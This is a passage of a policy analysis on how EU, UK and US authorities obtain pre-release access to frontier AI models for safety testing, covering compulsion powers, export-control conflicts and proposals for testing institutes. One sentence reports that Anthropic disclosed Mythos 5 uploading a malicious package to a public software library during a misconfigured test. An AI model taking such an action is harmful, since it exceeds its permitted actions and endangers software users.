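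A regulator also needs a standard for judging results. Martino Lena argues that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Until the AI Office has something similar, it might find troubling behaviour in a model and still struggle to show that the developer broke a rule.

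### The threat of compulsion

A legal power to compel access can work without anyone using it, if developers cooperate to avoid its use. This seems to have happened in the EU. In May the Commission said that once its powers began in August, it would secure access to Mythos "if needed", and in September ENISA had access to Mythos 5.

ENISA might well have received Anthropic's model in September even without the AI Act, so the order of events does not show that the threat of compulsion worked. Anthropic offered ENISA access around the end of May, two months before the powers to compel access began. American export controls then delayed this until they were removed on 30 June, and the EU could not have forced their removal by threatening Anthropic. Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the terms.

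The threat also concerned the Commission's powers, which ENISA does not have. Anthropic may have hoped that if ENISA had the model, the Commission would see no need to demand it for the AI Office. In that case the threat would have had some effect, but the regulator would still not have the model.

Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate besides the political pressure in Brussels. The Next Web notes that on 9 September, the day before Regnier confirmed ENISA's access, the company disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a misconfigured test. The disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to appear helpful that week, although the two sides had presumably settled the terms earlier. The Commission has not said what produced the agreement. The cause matters for the next model, because access negotiated over five months sets a very different precedent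 from access that a regulator obtains by using its powers.

UK AISI reportedly regained its access in October, although it had no power to compel developers to provide it. Pressure is a more plausible explanation in the United States, where Anthropic promised agencies earlier access after an order that took effect immediately. In May, the Commission warned only of action it might take three months later, under a law that might not have covered Mythos Preview.

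Threats could also make developers more cautious. RUSI writes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, but cites no evidence. A clear test would be a case in which a developer refused the office access, received a formal demand with a deadline and then complied, but there is no public record of one.

### When US law forbids what EU law demands

American export controls have not yet conflicted with the Commission's power to demand access, but only because the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June 2026, before that power began on 2 August. If they had overlapped, the Commission could have ordered Anthropic to give the AI Office a model that the Commerce Department had forbidden any foreigner to use. Articles 92 and 101 of the AI Act make no exception for a developer in that position.

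A complete export ban might prevent the conflict. If no European is allowed to use a model, the developer cannot sell it in the EU, and the Act may not apply. But Fable 5 had been on general release for three days when the June order arrived, so Anthropic had probably placed the underlying model on the EU market.

A narrower order could cause more trouble. Suppose the US government let Anthropic sell Fable 5 in Europe but barred foreign governments from Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The AI Office would have a good claim to test Mythos 5, because Europeans would be using another configuration of it. That claim would depend largely on which versions were on sale in the EU, which the Commission declined to discuss in September, Cornelißen reports.

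Moving the test to the United States would not necessarily help. The June directive also covered foreigners there, so it would have barred an AI Office official in San Francisco as well as one in Brussels. Testing on Anthropic's servers would also have failed, because the directive banned any use of the models, not just the export of copies. If a future order controlled only the weights, either arrangement could work, since European testers could use the model without holding the weights.

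Under a ban like the one in June, Americans would have to do the testing. The Commission could appoint American experts, or the AI Office could send its tests to CAISI or to the developer's American staff and receive the results. But the AI Office would then have to trust results it could not check, and other people would see tests meant only for the Commission. US officials might also decide that some results, such as working attack code, were too sensitive to send abroad.

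Before it came to that, the developer would presumably apply for an American licence and ask the Commission for more time. The US government could license access for allied governments' testers, much as it restored selected American organisations' access to Mythos 5 in June. The developer could also contest its own government's order. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. In June, Anthropic chose to comply with the order while arguing against it.

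The EU's response in June was diplomatic. The Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Since August the Commission has been able to threaten to restrict the developer's models in the EU. But that would punish European customers for an American decision, and the threat would have no force if the US government had already cut those customers off.

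It is unclear whether a fine could stand. A company that knowingly withholds a model to obey its government acts intentionally in the ordinary sense, but the Commission or the Court of Justice might treat the breach as less serious.

The Court of Justice's 1988 decision in *Wood Pulp*, a competition case, gives some guidance. American exporters argued that Europe should not punish an export cartel that US law allowed. The court answered that US law permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the companies could obey both US and European law. It did not decide what would follow if they could not.

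By that reasoning, a developer would have a serious defence if it were under a binding export order, but a weak one if it withheld a model because the White House had asked it to. Accounts differ on whether the White House asked or ordered developers to withhold models from UK AISI. Politico reported a request, while Butcher writes that it was an order. If the White House only asked developers to withhold models from the AI Office, they would have a weaker defence in Europe than under a formal ban.

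### Compulsory testing in Britain

Ed Newton-Rex's complaint that a voluntary institute "has no teeth" has gained influential support since September. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment. The report says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when public and company safety assessments differ.

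On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessments in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted worldwide spending on AI, more than £2 trillion a year, with the £80 million a year UK AISI receives.

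The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He told the BBC that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. Some evidence suggests that developers treat countries differently. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

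Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot explain the British figure. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how much harm stricter rules might do, though the EU's extra rules include much besides the AI Act. The figures also cover releases to customers, not access for testers.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute has a more basic objection, that Britain cannot count on early access to American models whatever it does. A British law would not solve this problem. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule covering models on sale in Britain might not have reached the model that prompted Newton-Rex's remark. British officials could have argued that Fable 5.1, already on general release, was the same model, but Anthropic could have answered that the US government had to agree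 first. The Commons committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

The October reversal suggests McBride was a little too pessimistic, but access that depends on a minister's lobbying is a poor basis for a strategy. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. UK AISI could presumably test such a model freely, but doing so would teach it little about the American models that British companies use.

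Meanwhile the government has sought some powers over foreign developers. In October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to Smith, would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

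Both descriptions may be right, because governments often take wide powers for narrow purposes. As Smith describes it, the amendment depends on important services using a model, so it would probably do little for testing before release. But a power to test foreign developers' systems is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning that British rules could drive those developers away.

The British government prefers an international agreement for pre-release testing. It hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common technical standards and independent verification. The agreement would be of little use to UK AISI without American support. Butcher reports that President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

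### Proposals for earlier access in the EU

The boldest proposal comes from Hungary, whose science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wants an EU "Frontier AI Safety Team" of experts who would join developers' work during development and testing. They could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). This would combine the early access that UK AISI often gets with powers like the Commission's.

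The AI Act exempts research, so the EU would probably have to amend the law or get developers to agree. The US government might also object, since it has wanted to see new models before foreign governments do. Tanács pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay that also called for independent experts in development and testing. Anthropic might therefore accept a weaker version voluntarily, but Tanács does not think companies' promises are enough.

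The EU could instead set up a testing institute with no enforcement duties, so that developers would have less to fear from sharing unfinished models. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, recommends that countries such as Germany copy UK AISI, which can pay more than the British government usually does and can hire foreigners. An EU institute could do the same and might avoid some of the AI Office's recruitment problems. The evaluation capacity the Commission has promised for 2027 could perhaps become such an institute.

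If the institute had to report alarming findings to the AI Office, developers would treat it as a branch of the regulator. If it could not report them, the EU would know about a danger that its own regulator could not act on. As a compromise, the institute could report only severe risks that the developer had failed to fix within a set time.

Even a well-designed institute might not have got access to Mythos Preview in April. Germany's BSI, which also has no enforcement role here, did not get it. American approval was probably the main obstacle, and if so, a new institute would have faced it too.

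Writing early access into the Code of Practice would be easier. Signatories could, for example, promise the AI Office three weeks of access before release to any model they intended to sell in the EU. That would avoid the dispute over the research exemption, because the developers would have agreed to the access. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer. Christoph mentions a planned two-year review cycle, which would make 2027 a natural time to add the promise.

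But the Code is voluntary, so developers could reject the new commitment or withdraw from the Code. American companies might also insist on an exception for models under review by their own government. The commitment would then not cover the most capable models, which the AI Office most needs to see early.

Christoph's own proposal is more modest. He wants the AI Office to set a common format for reporting test results and to endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators, covering their independence and depth of access. Regulators could then use each other's results without repeating every test. The AI Office could study a pre-release test by UK AISI, knowing exactly what access the testers had received, and use its own powers only to fill the gaps. The AI Office would still depend on the developer being willing to give UK AISI access.

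The Commission has continued to seek cooperation since gaining its powers. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier developers for talks and called for international collaboration on testing, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the AI Act while calling for closer work among national AI safety bodies. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the AI Office advised the EU to secure access to frontier models with trusted partners, noting that development is concentrated overseas and that less capable models are an imperfect substitute.
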